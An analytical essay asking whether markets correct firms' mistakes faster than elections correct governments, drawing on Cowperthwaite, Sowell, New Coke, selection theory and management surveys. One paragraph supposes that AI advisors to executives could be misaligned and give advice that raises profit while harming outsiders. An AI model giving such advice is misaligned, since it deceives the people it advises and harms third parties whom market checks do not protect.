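# Do Markets Correct Firms Faster Than Elections Correct Governments?

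## The claim that markets correct firms faster than voters correct governments

Outside correction here means pressure from people or forces outside an organisation that ends or repairs a mistaken decision. Customers can buy elsewhere, lenders can refuse a loan, shareholders can vote out a board, and voters can turn out a government. Many economists and officials, most of them defenders of free markets, have long held that outside correction works faster on firms than on governments, because a firm faces its customers every day and a government faces its voters every few years.

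### The argument and its authors

John Cowperthwaite, the financial secretary of Hong Kong, gave the claim its best-known wording in the budget debate of 24 March 1966. Credit had expanded too fast the year before, and investors had put too much money into property and shares. Y. K. Kan, a member of the Hong Kong Legislative Council, asked whether someone could have acted effectively before matters got out of hand. Cowperthwaite found it odd to expect officials to have known what businessmen plainly had not. He added that even if his own forecasts had been right, he would have been wrong to impose restrictions based on them. He argued that private decisions, "even if often mistaken", were likely to do less harm in the long run than central ones, "and certainly the harm is likely to be counteracted faster".

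The remark also circulates in a distorted form. In a comment at Econlib (2009), an economics website, a reader describes private decisions as "less likely to do harm", which changes a claim about how much harm they do into one about how often they do it. Cowperthwaite meant that businessmen's errors do less harm and end sooner, not that businessmen seldom err.

He had given his reasons four years earlier, while resisting calls for a five-year plan. In the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Official Report of Proceedings* (1962), he argues that many separate business decisions produce a wiser result than a single decision by a government or board, because a government or board knows too little and adapts too slowly. He tied the argument to Hong Kong, whose supplies and markets were mostly abroad, and conceded that a government with unused resources and a captive home market could plan its economy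 to some extent. Hong Kong had no elected legislators at the time, so Cowperthwaite was comparing scattered decisions with central ones, not markets with elections.

In a 1982 lecture, *Competition in the Public Sector*, excerpted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, the American economist Harold Demsetz observed that consumers discipline firms "on a continuing basis", while voters must wait for an election. Poor quality or dishonesty soon makes it harder for a firm to sell its goods or raise capital. Demsetz saw a benefit as well as a drawback in the long gap between elections. Many policies take years to judge, and a government that had to answer to voters every month could not attempt them. But the delay also gives politicians room for opportunism.

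The economist Thomas Sowell puts more weight on how clear the signal is. In *Intellectuals and Society* (2009; passage reprinted by Cafe Hayek), he writes that few things in politics are as unmistakable as "red ink on the bottom line" is in business. Officials may escape blame for a disaster if voters do not understand its causes. They also have good reason to deny their mistakes. Sowell says in *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018; quoted by Cafe Hayek, 2021) that an elected official who admits to a mistake that hurts millions of voters risks ending their career, whereas a business that fails to notice its mistakes can go bankrupt however well it did before. His broadest claim, in Econlib's *More Wisdom from Thomas Sowell* (2023), is that decision makers in the market face "continuous and consequential feedback" that is harder to escape than any feedback in politics.

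The strongest version of the claim is that firms correct their mistakes faster than governments even if businessmen are no cleverer than ministers. Econlib's *The Virtues of Failing Fast* grants that most new ideas are terrible, whoever has them, and attributes the difference entirely to how quickly people identify and drop the bad ones. Sowell had argued much the same in *Knowledge and Decisions* (1980). In a passage quoted in a review essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, he asks less how well informed the first decision was than "how effectively feedback controls subsequent modifications". No government is in quite the same position as a firm, which continually sees its losses in figures that are hard to dispute and runs out of money if it ignores them for long enough.

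Some popular versions overstate this argument. The John Locke Foundation, a think tank in North Carolina, describes officials as "lacking any feedback loop", but those who stand for re-election get feedback from voters. Truth on the Market's *Knowledge, Decisions, and Noncompetes* (2023) contrasts stock markets, where traders take in news by the minute, with the US Supreme Court, whose precedents take years or decades to overturn. But this compares a change in price with a change in a decision. A share price can fall within a minute of a bad announcement while the managers go ahead with what they announced.

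### New Coke

The favourite illustration of this claim is New Coke. On 23 April 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its 99-year-old formula with a new one, and on 11 July it brought the old one back. In 2015, after the death of Donald Keough, a former president of the company, David Boaz of the Cato Institute contrasted that reversal (he gave it as under 11 weeks; it was 79 days) with a list of American and foreign political failures. By his count the Vietnam War lasted about 14 years, the Iraq War 8 years and 9 months, alcohol prohibition 13 years, federal control of airline prices and routes 47, and Soviet communism 74. Boaz attributed the difference to incentives. He argued that a business that makes a mistake loses customers and knows it at once, and its owners have their own money at stake, while officials who fail to solve a problem may get a bigger budget. Carden's *What if New Coke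 Had Been a Government Program?* makes the same argument with the same example.

Coca-Cola's history complicates the claim. The company's *New Coke* reports that the brand's lead over its main competitor had been slipping for 15 consecutive years before 1985, which is longer than the Vietnam War by Boaz's count. The company introduced New Coke to stop that decline. Nearly 200,000 consumers tested the new taste and preferred it, but the tests missed how attached people were to the old drink. The same firm, facing the same competition, reversed a bad recipe in 79 days after failing for 15 years to halt a slow decline. Even the date of the reversal depends on what counts as correction. The old formula returned in July 1985, but New Coke stayed on sale beside it and disappeared only in the early 2000s, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports.

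Boaz's list has its own problems. Soviet citizens had no competitive elections, so the 74 years are not evidence of how quickly voters correct governments. A firm can undo a change of recipe more easily than a government can undo a war. Some entries, such as the prohibition of marijuana, count as mistakes only for readers who already think they are. Boaz also counts from the start of each policy, though for some policies it was years before a fair observer could have called them failures.

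The examples are not a fair sample, because people remember the firm that turned round fastest and the government that took longest. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large a gap this selection alone can create. If 100 corporate errors and 100 government errors all have the same constant chance of correction on any given day, and errors last five years on average, the quickest corporate correction will come after about 18 days on average (five years divided by 100). The slowest government correction will take about 26 years on average (five years multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/100). Comparing only those two cases would give a starker contrast than New Coke and Vietnam, even though the firms and governments in the calculation correct errors at the same rate.

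In 2009, Arnold Kling and Nick Schulz argued that markets correct their excesses quickly once people recognise them. Walt French, an Econlib reader, made a related complaint, asking for a broader view of all markets to reduce the bias of looking back at chosen cases. A fair test would list comparable errors by firms and governments, including those never corrected, and count the years each correction took.

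### Caplan's objection

Bryan Caplan, himself a severe critic of voters, challenged the reasoning behind this claim at Econlib (2008). Public choice economists, who study politics with the tools of economics, often explain the weakness of democracy by two features of voting. It is infrequent, so voters must live with their choice until the next election, and it is bundled, so they must accept or reject a party's whole programme. Caplan argued that the most important market decisions have both features. People seldom buy a house or change jobs, each option combines many good and bad points, and a disappointed buyer cannot easily start again. Buyers cope by shopping around beforehand, and sellers by finding out what buyers want. In his view, parties and voters could do the same. An unhappy owner can always sell the house, but Caplan noted that unhappy voters can sometimes hold a recall election,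 and that both are difficult but do happen.

Jeffrey Friedman defends markets because they let ignorant people experiment, but in Cato Unbound's *The Answer May Be Libertarianism* (2006) he concedes that this advantage shrinks as decisions become harder to repeat. His examples are careers, retirement saving and houses.

Caplan thought housing and labour markets work a good deal better than democracy, and inferred that something other than frequency and bundling must explain why. The economist Donald Wittman, according to Caplan's lecture notes at George Mason University, concludes instead that elections work as well as markets. Caplan's readers suggested several explanations for the difference he saw. One pointed out that a worker can quit alone and bear the cost alone, whereas a voter who would gladly pay for a recall still has to persuade a majority. Another said the important thing is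 who chooses the timing, since a homeowner decides when to sell but the electoral calendar binds everyone at once. A third noted that although each person rarely buys a house, somebody buys one every day.

That last reply is the strongest defense of Demsetz. Even if no customer ever buys twice, a builder of shoddy houses loses sales this month if buyers have found out about last year's houses. That can take a while for something people buy once in ten years. Demsetz included this condition himself when he wrote that a firm feels the effect of poor quality quickly "once it is discovered".

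### The steps of a correction and the kinds of error

Outside correction takes four steps. The first is detection, when someone notices that things are going badly. The second is attribution, when they trace the trouble to the decision that caused it. The third is sanction, when someone loses sales, a job or a seat as a result. The fourth is repair, when the decision changes or whoever made it goes. Correction can stall at any step. Sowell's voters who do not understand a disaster have detected it but not traced it to its cause. If a new government keeps the policy of the one it defeated, voters have imposed a sanction, but the policy has not been repaired.

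Coca-Cola reversed New Coke quickly because each step of the correction was easy. Calls to the company's hotline rose from 400 a day to 1,500 by June 1985. The cause was clear because the company had changed one thing, on a date it had announced. Angry customers threatened the brand directly, and the company could return to the old formula. It had none of these advantages during the 15-year slide before New Coke. Managers could see the decline in the figures but not its cause, and the company's best guess, that taste was to blame, led it to New Coke.

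Market correction also depends on who bears the damage. Losses can reveal an unprofitable error, a decision that lowers the firm's own profit, but not an external harm, which falls on people outside the firm and need not lower its profit. Donella Meadows, a systems analyst who admired markets as feedback devices, gave the example of fuel, whose price leaves out the cost to human health and the environment of burning it. A firm that sells such fuel may be doing great harm while its profits rise, and customers who like the price will reward it. Meadows also counted government bailouts of bankrupt companies as a case of missing feedback, so even an unprofitable error can outlast the losses it causes. Governments can likewise cause external harm, by damaging the interests of foreigners or people not yet born, who have no vote.

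The distinction matters for a current argument about AI. Executives have begun to take advice from AI systems, and some researchers worry that an advisor could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a different goal from the people it advises. Sceptics answer with a version of Cowperthwaite's claim, that rivals, creditors, raiders or investors will soon stop a firm that follows bad advice, while a badly advised government can carry on until the next election. If they are right, AI advice needs less supervision in boardrooms than in ministries. But their argument holds only if the bad advice loses money and the losses bring a correction before the damage grows serious. Advice that raised profit at the expense of outsiders would not meet the first condition.

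### Frequency is not speed

The speed of correction depends on how often someone reviews a decision and how likely each review is to end the error. Defenders of the claim mostly discuss the frequency of reviews. A short derivation shows how the likelihood that each one ends the error can also affect the speed.

Suppose that reviews come every T years and that each one, whatever happened at those before it, ends the error with probability p. An error that begins at a random moment between two reviews waits T/2 years, on average, for the first. If each review succeeds with probability p, it takes 1/p reviews on average to get a success, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. After the first review, therefore, another 1/p − 1 intervals of T years go by. The expected wait is

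T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

In an invented example, a firm's owners review its results every quarter, and each review has a 2% chance of ending a given error. With T = 0.25 and p = 0.02, the expected wait is 0.25 × (50 − 0.5), or about 12.4 years. A government faces an election every four years, and each election has a 40% chance of ending the error. With T = 4 and p = 0.4, the expected wait is 4 × (2.5 − 0.5), or 8 years. The firm takes longer even though it gets sixteen reviews for every election, because the chance that at least one of those reviews ends the error is only 28%, compared with 40% for the election.

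The example does not show that elections are faster. If each quarterly review succeeded a little over 3% of the time, the firm would match the government at 8 years, and at 10% it would need less than two and a half years. Frequent reviews are an advantage, and a modest success rate is enough to make the firm faster. But that rate has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from how often reviews happen.

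The four steps suggest why p might be low. A review ends an error only if all four succeed, so p is the product of their chances of success, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each chance is 80%, p is about 41%, and if each is 38%, p is about 2%. The public choice school's complaints also fit the formula. Infrequent elections make T large, and bundling makes p small because a voter who dislikes one policy may re-elect the government for the sake of the others.

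The formula makes frequent reviews look more effective than they are because it gives every error the same p. In practice, a review that misses an error once may miss it again for the same reason. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a firm's errors are fairly visible, with a 3.5% chance of correction each quarter, and half are obscure, with a 0.5% chance. The average chance is still 2%, but the average wait rises from 12.4 years to about 28, nearly all of it due to the obscure half. The extreme case is an external harm that never affects profit. If the owners look only at profit, p is zero for that harm, and more frequent reviews would not correct it.

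## How profit and loss select among firms

In the economic theory of market selection, an industry can correct mistakes without anyone noticing them or tracing their causes. Firms with profitable methods grow while those with unprofitable methods shrink or close, so the industry ends up with better methods even if no manager reconsiders. If market selection works quickly, it matters much less that firms often fail to detect their mistakes or identify the causes.

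### Survival without foresight

The American economist Armen Alchian gave the theory its modern form in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that no firm can set out to maximise profit in an uncertain world, because each choice has a range of possible results. A firm can only end up making money or losing it. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote, and it makes no difference whether the profits came from careful reasoning, habit or luck.

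In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Those on the other roads never turn round and eventually run out of petrol. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where the remaining travellers will be, though none of them planned their route. Alchian also gives a business example. Suppose wages rise and every employer says in a survey that he will not change his workforce. Firms that happen to use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. The industry has adjusted even though no firm changed its workforce.

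Alchian claimed only modest results for this process. A firm has to do better only than its actual rivals, so a mistake they all share puts none of them at a disadvantage. He also warned against treating survival as proof of good judgement, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players have won equally often. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years and a dozen or so, through their heirs, after a thousand. (The chance that a pair is still playing after N tosses is about √(2/πN), which gives about 80 and 8.) A century in business is therefore weak evidence of a firm's good judgement unless one knows how many firms started and what risks they took.

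Milton Friedman used the idea to defend standard economics in 1953. He argued that, whatever drives a businessman, firms whose behaviour happens to match profit maximisation will prosper and expand while the rest lose resources, so economists may treat the firms they observe as if they maximised profit. Stephen Enke had said much the same in 1951 about industries with active competition, as Blume and Easley (2007) recount in *Market Competition and Selection*. Friedman's claim is much stronger than Alchian's. The *Special Issue Introduction* (2017) to a set of evolutionary papers in the journal *Strategy Science* points out that Alchian expected selection to favour the relatively better firms, which need not be the best possible ones. Friedman also allowed that a losing firm can carry on if someone adds resources from outside. Those resources can come from a lender, a parent company or a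 government.

### Winter's objections

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter asked what would have to be true for Friedman's conclusion to follow. He built a formal model in which profitable firms reinvest and grow, loss-making firms shrink, and each firm follows its own fixed rule for setting output and prices. Hodgson remarked in *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) that economists still quoted Friedman's essay often but knew Winter's reply less well. The reply, which Tokumaru describes in full in *Innovation and Organization*, raises three difficulties.

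A poor method can remain the most common in an industry, however badly it does, if enough new firms keep entering with it. A profitable method can also stop being profitable as the firm using it expands, because the expansion changes the prices of what the firm buys and sells.

The last and most fundamental difficulty is inheritance. Profit rewards what a firm did this year, but what it does next year depends on the rule it follows. Two firms with different rules may take the same action today and earn the same profit. Selection cannot separate them until conditions change, and stay changed long enough to ruin one of them. If a firm's behaviour this year had no connection with its behaviour last year, selection would have no lasting difference to act on. Edith Penrose made a related criticism of Alchian in 1952. Selection takes time, and a firm that really acted at random would not perform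 badly consistently enough for competition to eliminate it.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and Richard Nelson argue that firms persist in their routines, or settled ways of doing things. Some routines govern daily operations, some govern investment, and some change the other two kinds. Profitable firms expand, while unprofitable ones contract and are more likely to search for new routines. The theory therefore includes both selection among firms and clumsy learning within them. When Nelson and Winter held prices fixed and gave every firm access to the same technology, the most profitable rule eventually won. They knew this might not happen if prices changed, because the ranking of rules by profit can change with the market.

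Two decades later, Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, worked out what happens then. In their model, firms can invest only what they have earned. If two firms' owners are equally patient, a profit-maximising firm that consistently earns a higher return drives the other out, as Friedman said. But as capital moves towards profitable firms, prices shift and different firms become profitable, so the economy can cycle for ever without settling at an efficient point. Letting firms raise money from investors weakens Friedman's view further. Investors who forecast correctly never fund badly run firms in the first place, so there are none for selection to remove. Those who forecast badly may fund one, and in some of the examples their wealth grows and they keep the firm going indefinitely.

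Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found in 1999 that a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out cash above a certain level, which leaves it open to bankruptcy after a run of bad years. A different policy would give it the best chance of survival. Results like these prove that competition need not remove badly run firms, but they do not measure how often it fails to.

### The Price equation

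George Price's equation, from population genetics, makes it easier to see what selection requires. Let zᵢ measure how much of some trait firm i has, for example 1 if it keeps careful accounts and 0 if it doesn't. Let wᵢ be the firm's growth factor, its size at the end of the year divided by its size at the start. With averages across the industry weighted by starting size and marked by a bar or an E, the change in the average trait over the year is

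Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ)/w̄ + E(wᵢΔzᵢ)/w̄.

The covariance in the first term measures how far firms with more of the trait outgrow the others. The second term is the average change in the trait within firms, giving more weight to fast-growing firms. It covers all such changes, whether a manager repairs an error, a firm copies a rival's method well or badly, or a good workshop declines after its foreman retires.

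If all firms have the same amount of the trait, or all grow at the same rate, the covariance is zero and selection has no effect. Inheritance enters through the second term. In an invented industry, half the capacity belongs to careful firms, which grow by 10% this year, and half to careless firms, which don't grow. The careful firms go from 50 units to 55, which raises the careful share of capacity from 50% to 55/105, or 52.4%, if the five new units are run as carefully as the old fifty. If the new units are only as good as the industry average, half of them are careless, and the careful share stays at 52.5/105, or 50%, even though the careful firms have grown.

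The equation also applies to harmful traits. If dumping waste in a river saves money, firms that dump tend to grow faster, and selection spreads the practice. When the harm falls on people outside the firm, as it does here, faster selection causes more damage.

It also gives a speed. Suppose the better type of firm grows s faster per year than the worse type, compounding continuously, and passes on its quality perfectly. The ratio of better to worse then multiplies by e^(st) over t years. For the better type to go from 10% of the industry to 90%, that ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so

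t = ln(81)/s ≈ 4.39/s.

At s = 5% this takes 88 years, and at s = 10% it takes 44. If the better type starts with 1% of the industry, it takes 136 years at s = 5%.

A growth gap of 5% a year is large, because a difference in profit affects growth only to the extent that firms reinvest. If one type earns 12% on its capital and the other 8%, and both reinvest half, the growth gap s is 2% a year and the change takes 220 years. A single weak firm also declines slowly relative to its rivals. If it grows 5% a year more slowly than they do, it takes about 14 years to fall to half its former relative size, and a country that votes every four years holds at least three elections in that time. But the formula covers only gradual displacement, and a firm that is losing money and has little in reserve can fail within months.

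### Do firms have descendants?

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the inheritance problem nearly rules out the idea that firms evolve. He grants that companies compete, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new ones. But much of a company's character comes from its senior people, and a spin-off can't copy them. If companies barely resemble their ancestors four generations back, the effects of selection can accumulate over at most about four generations. DNA is copied with roughly one error per hundred million bases in each generation, and a gene with a 3% advantage still takes 768 generations to spread. Yudkowsky estimates that even if companies had copied themselves perfectly, they would have had ten generations at most.

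Yudkowsky compares companies to stars. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be seen, so the visible stars are disproportionately durable. But new stars do not inherit the durability of old ones, and nobody expects stars to contain elaborate machinery for burning longer. Where companies have elaborate and useful features, Yudkowsky credits the people who designed them and thinks that whether the company later went bankrupt explains only a little more.

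Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher and essayist, makes a similar argument in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. Firms vary and die, but they do not replicate. If they did, descendants of the best-run company of fifty years ago would now dominate every industry. Instead, a spin-off may lack whatever made its parent good, and firms in the same business differ widely in efficiency for long periods. Branwen contrasts this with software such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, every copy of which plays as well as the original. A firm run by copyable AI might pass on its strengths in the same way. Branwen also claims that, new technology aside, the average corporation is hardly more efficient than it was fifty years ago, but this claim deserves less weight because he gives no figures for it.

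Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, offer a reply, though they were not responding to either writer. They think it is a mistake to look for copies of whole firms, because habits and routines are what get copied, and firms carry them much as animals carry genes. They use a strict test for copying: the source must cause the copy, resemble it, supply the information that makes them alike, and continue to exist afterward. Habits meet this test because one person's way of working leads others, through imitation, incentive or convention, to work the same way until it becomes their habit too. Alchian had already named imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity.

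This establishes that firms inherit something but not how faithfully, and Yudkowsky's argument is about fidelity. Hodgson and Knudsen call the copies imperfect, and they are alike in outward behaviour, whatever produces it in each person. A change to the growth example shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose the better type again grows 5% a year faster, but 4% of its capacity slips back to the ordinary standard each year as founders leave and routines decay. If p is the better type's share and s is its growth advantage, selection adds s·p(1 − p) a year and slippage at rate m removes m·p, so the share stops rising at 1 − m/s, which here is 20%. The share can pass 90% only if slippage stays below 0.5% a year, and at 5% or more the better type disappears.

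Copying by rivals, by contrast, helps the better type spread. Suppose an ordinary firm's chance of converting in a given year is 15% multiplied by the better type's current share, because good examples are easier to find when they are common. Then copying adds 15 points to s, and with no slippage the rise from 10% to 90% takes 22 years instead of 88. So imitation can matter more than the growth and death of firms, and most of the disagreement between Branwen and the evolutionary economists is about how well imitation works.

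Losses can put badly run firms out of business even if inheritance is weak, meaning that successful firms pass on few of their strengths to new ones. Weak inheritance does more damage to the hope that markets steadily improve firms, because it removes the prospect that the same errors become rarer. If the firms that replace the failures are just as error-prone, losses have to weed out the bad firms in each new batch.

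### One bit of feedback

Branwen asks the reader to imagine running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Over the years, its people make millions of decisions about whom to hire, what to advertise and which shop to rent, but the outcome provides only one bit of information about all of them. If the company fails, that bit doesn't show whether the cause was the accountant, the research budget, a new regulation or the choice of city. AI researchers call the task of working out what caused an outcome the credit-assignment problem, and this is the attribution step of outside correction in its hardest form. Even one bit is a generous estimate, because for a firm with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, learning whether it failed provides about 0.08 bits on average.

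Branwen uses machine learning to show how poor attribution slows learning. An evolutionary method tries many slightly different programs and selects among them using only their final scores. A somewhat better method counts every move in a won game as good and every move in a lost game as bad. This mislabels many moves, but it cuts the number of trials needed by a factor of three to ten. One program trained this way on the video game Pong still played about 200,000 games before it was slightly better than the built-in opponent. A system called PILCO, which builds a model of its surroundings and traces each result back through the model, can learn a simple balancing task in as few as ten attempts, while standard methods may struggle to learn it in 10,000. But PILCO requires too much computation to work on much harder problems.

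Firms use budgets, sales figures and forecasts to judge how they are doing before bankruptcy does it for them. Branwen's essay treats this planning as the inner of two levels. It is fast and detailed but may aim at the wrong thing, as when a company chases daily users while its cash runs out. The outer level, which corrects such mistakes, is profit and, finally, bankruptcy, a slow and crude test that no firm can cheat for ever. DeepMind used a similar two-level method to train agents to play a capture-the-flag video game. Each of 30 agents learned quickly from points it earned during play, although an agent could pile up points and still lose. Between rounds, DeepMind replaced the agents that won least with altered copies of better ones, which kept the points system tied to winning.

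I find this account of why markets need both planning inside firms and the outside test of profit and loss persuasive, but it suggests that correction may be slower than a defender of markets might hope. Day to day, a firm's own planning does nearly all the correcting. If that planning goes wrong, correction depends on profit and loss, which can be slow. Branwen notes that a large company like Sears may take decades to go out of business. Profit and loss also measure only money, so they miss the harm a firm does to outsiders.

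In *Selection*, a chapter of his book on how organisations adapt, Daniel Levinthal points out that the market pays firms and firms pay people, so market results reach employees only through the firm's accounts and bonus schemes. The firm has to assign credit among its employees, and it can get this wrong. Levinthal adds that selection responds to present performance, which may be a poor guide to later performance. In a model he built with Hart Posen, firms that perfected one part of the business first, such as the technology, made quick gains and more often survived early rounds of selection. Firms that developed technology, manufacturing and marketing together failed more often, but those that survived did better on average.

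### The trouble with copying survivors

If selection is fast because firms imitate each other, it matters whom they imitate. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, show that it can be a mistake to imitate the firm that has lasted longest, though it is the obvious choice. They simulated an industry of 50 firms, each equally likely to have high skill (1) or low skill (0). A firm's performance was its skill plus a luck term, drawn once on entry and kept for life. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth.

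The proportion of skilled firms rose steadily when luck followed a bell curve. When luck came from a distribution with far more extreme values, the proportion rose at first and then fell back towards one half, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

This is because a firm needs extraordinary performance to last that long, and under the second distribution extraordinary performance is almost entirely luck. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a firm performing at x is skilled. With the distribution used in the simulation (Student's t with one degree of freedom), those odds are (1 + x²) to (1 + (x − 1)²). The chance of high skill is therefore 72% at x = 1.6, 55% at x = 10, and 51% at x = 50.

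The result depends on luck that lasts, such as an early patent or a good location. When Denrell and colleagues had each firm draw new luck every period, the proportion of skilled firms rose under both distributions, because each period was a new test. Lasting luck is common enough in business for the warning to matter, though the simulation does not measure how common it is.

Size can also mislead imitators. In a model by the organisation theorist William Barnett, institutional advantages protect large organisations from failure even when they compete weakly. Barnett predicted that large survivors would therefore put less competitive pressure on others, and found that they did, as the *Special Issue Introduction* describes. The large, old firms in an industry may thus be among its weaker competitors. A firm also succeeds as a whole, and Winter pointed out in 1991, in a passage Tokumaru quotes,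 that rivals who copy a successful firm may copy its mistakes along with its strengths.

### Where selection is fast

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* contrasts farming with traditional medicine, though its example concerns cultures rather than firms. Farmers get a harvest every year, cause and effect are fairly plain, and a bad method means hunger. Traditional farming practices became reasonably good, though still far less productive than modern methods. Healers' patients often recovered or died regardless of treatment, and Branwen judges that even after centuries of use, hardly any remedies worked apart from simple ones like setting bones.

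Firms can learn most easily from their results when customers respond at once and the firm changes one thing at a time, as when an online shop alters a price and watches the orders. Selection between such firms is quick if the losing firm has little money in reserve and nobody willing to provide more, and if a better rival already exists and has room to expand before its growth erodes the prices that made it profitable. It also helps a great deal if the better method is simple enough for outsiders to copy. New Coke met most of these conditions, but Coca-Cola was in no danger of failing, and its managers reversed the decision themselves.

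A mistake that costs a firm a little every year triggers hardly any of the market's checks. Suppose bad decisions take one percentage point a year off a firm's growth and do nothing else. The firm stays profitable, its lenders have no reason to worry, and it takes 69 years to fall to half its former size relative to its rivals.

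## How long badly run firms survive competition and bankruptcy

To measure how quickly markets remove badly run firms, economists must judge management without looking at profits. If they called a firm well run just because it made money, the claim that competition punishes bad management would be true by definition.

### Measuring management

The World Management Survey, which economists began developing in 2002, rates firms by what their managers do. An interviewer telephones a plant manager, talks for about 45 minutes and scores 18 practices from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The practices cover shop-floor operations, monitoring, targets and incentives. The interviewer asks open questions, such as how the firm promotes people, and keeps asking for examples until the firm's usual practice is clear. On promotion, a firm scores low if it rewards only long service and high if it looks for ability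 and effort.

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries*, reported the first large set of results, from 732 manufacturers with 50 to 10,000 employees in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' finances. To check the scores, a second interviewer phoned a second manager at 64 of the firms, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73. Firms that scored very low the first time tended to score low again, so a low score was not usually the result of a bad interview.

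The survey has since reached more than 20,000 firms in 35 countries, according to Bloom (2023). Its main drawback is cost, and *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021) gives a figure of $300 to $500 an interview. The US Census Bureau uses a cheaper method. It sends plants a form with 16 multiple-choice questions, scores each answer from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019), in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, analysed the 2010 and 2015 waves, each of about 35,000 plants. Because of a clerical mistake in 2010, two people at each of some 500 plants filled in the form separately. Their answers differed enough to imply that about 45% of the variation in scores is measurement error, so the true links between management and survival are probably stronger than the measured ones.

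Both surveys measure how competently a firm runs its daily business. They leave out pricing, mergers, finance and most strategic decisions. For example, launching New Coke in 1985 would not have changed Coca-Cola's score. The results below are therefore better evidence about chronic bad management than about single bad decisions, which may be easier to notice and undo.

### The badly run tail

Of the 732 firms, 7.0%, or about 51, scored two or less. These firms had only basic control of the shop floor, little monitoring of work or people, ineffective targets, and weak arrangements for rewarding good staff or removing bad ones. More than half of the variation in scores was between firms in the same country and industry, and the low scorers were not concentrated in a few backward industries.

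Bloom and Van Reenen traced about half of this tail of badly run firms to weak competition and primogeniture, the custom of handing the family firm to the eldest son. Among firms that had few or no competitors, or that had passed to an eldest son, 9.7% scored two or less, compared with 2.9% of the rest. Weak competition accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.

Family ownership by itself did no harm. Family firms that hired an outsider as chief executive were, if anything, slightly better managed than firms with other owners. Management was worse when the eldest son inherited the job, perhaps because he had little reason to prepare for a position that was his from birth. About 15% of the French and British firms had chosen their chief executive this way, against 3% of the German and American ones. A family may also accept a lower return for the pleasure of running the business that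 bears its name. Creditors have no reason to object as long as the firm pays its debts, and nobody else can dismiss the chief executive.

Among firms with many competitors and no eldest son in charge, one of 156 American firms (0.6%) scored two or less, compared with eight of 152 European firms (5.3%). The numbers are small, but they suggest that having many competitors is not always enough to eliminate the worst firms. Bloom and Van Reenen could not establish whether competition works by closing bad firms or by pushing managers to improve. They found only weak evidence that it closes bad firms, and no evidence in the hours managers worked that it pushes them to improve.

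Bad management also seems to last. In 1947, a British productivity mission sent to the United States under the Marshall Plan named efficient management as the main American advantage. Nearly sixty years later, Britain had the lowest average management score of the four countries and the United States had the highest. The comparison is loose because the mission used no scoring system and many of the firms were different.

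Management practices still vary widely in newer surveys. In the Census Bureau's 2010 survey, 18% of plants had adopted at least three-quarters of the practices listed, and 27% had adopted fewer than half. The 2021 survey drew over 36,000 responses. The Bureau's *New Data on Structured Management Practices for Manufacturing Establishments Now Available* (2023) reports average industry scores from 0.366 in clothing to 0.642 in primary metals. Just under 40% of plants reported moving or dismissing an underperforming worker within six months of identifying the problem. *The International Empirics of Management* (Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues, 2024) combines similar surveys from 14 countries. Management varied widely within each country, including the United States, where competition is strong.

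### Productivity gaps within an industry

Firms also differ widely in productivity, which can be measured without relying on the tastes of the consultants who designed the questions, as low scores might. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, compared plants within narrow American manufacturing industries. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured labour, capital and materials. In China and India the ratio was more than five.

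According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024), a plant at the 75th percentile of productivity in the average manufacturing industry produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work in 2021 as one at the 25th, up from about 2.3 times in 1987. The gap may have widened because the best plants improved faster than the rest, rather than because competition weakened. An industry with a narrow gap is also not necessarily improving. Makers of vehicle bodies and trailers are unusually alike in productivity, but their industry was hardly more productive in 2021 than in 1987. Productivity in the drinks industry, where plants differ much more, rose by about 23% over the same period.

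How long an individual plant stays behind is harder to say. Syverson calls the differences between plants persistent and reports that 60% to 80% of a plant's lead or lag carries over from one year to the next. If a plant kept 70% of its lag every year, only 3% would remain after a decade, which would suggest that markets work quickly. But the same figure also fits a much slower market. If 70% of the variation between plants is permanent and the other 30% is luck, drawn afresh every year, then on average 70% of a plant's lag remains after one year and 70% still remains after ten. One-year figures cannot distinguish the two cases. Baily (1992) followed plants for longer and found that the leaders tended to stay on top for long periods, which favours the slower case.

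Syverson (2004) argues that whether an efficient plant can undercut its rivals until they close depends on how easily customers can switch to another product. A buyer who needs heavy goods delivered locally, or who is attached to a brand, will not switch for a slightly lower price, so the inefficient producer keeps the sale. Bloom and Van Reenen describe a study of American cement in which tougher competition went with higher average productivity and a smaller productivity gap between plants, as the least efficient dropped out.

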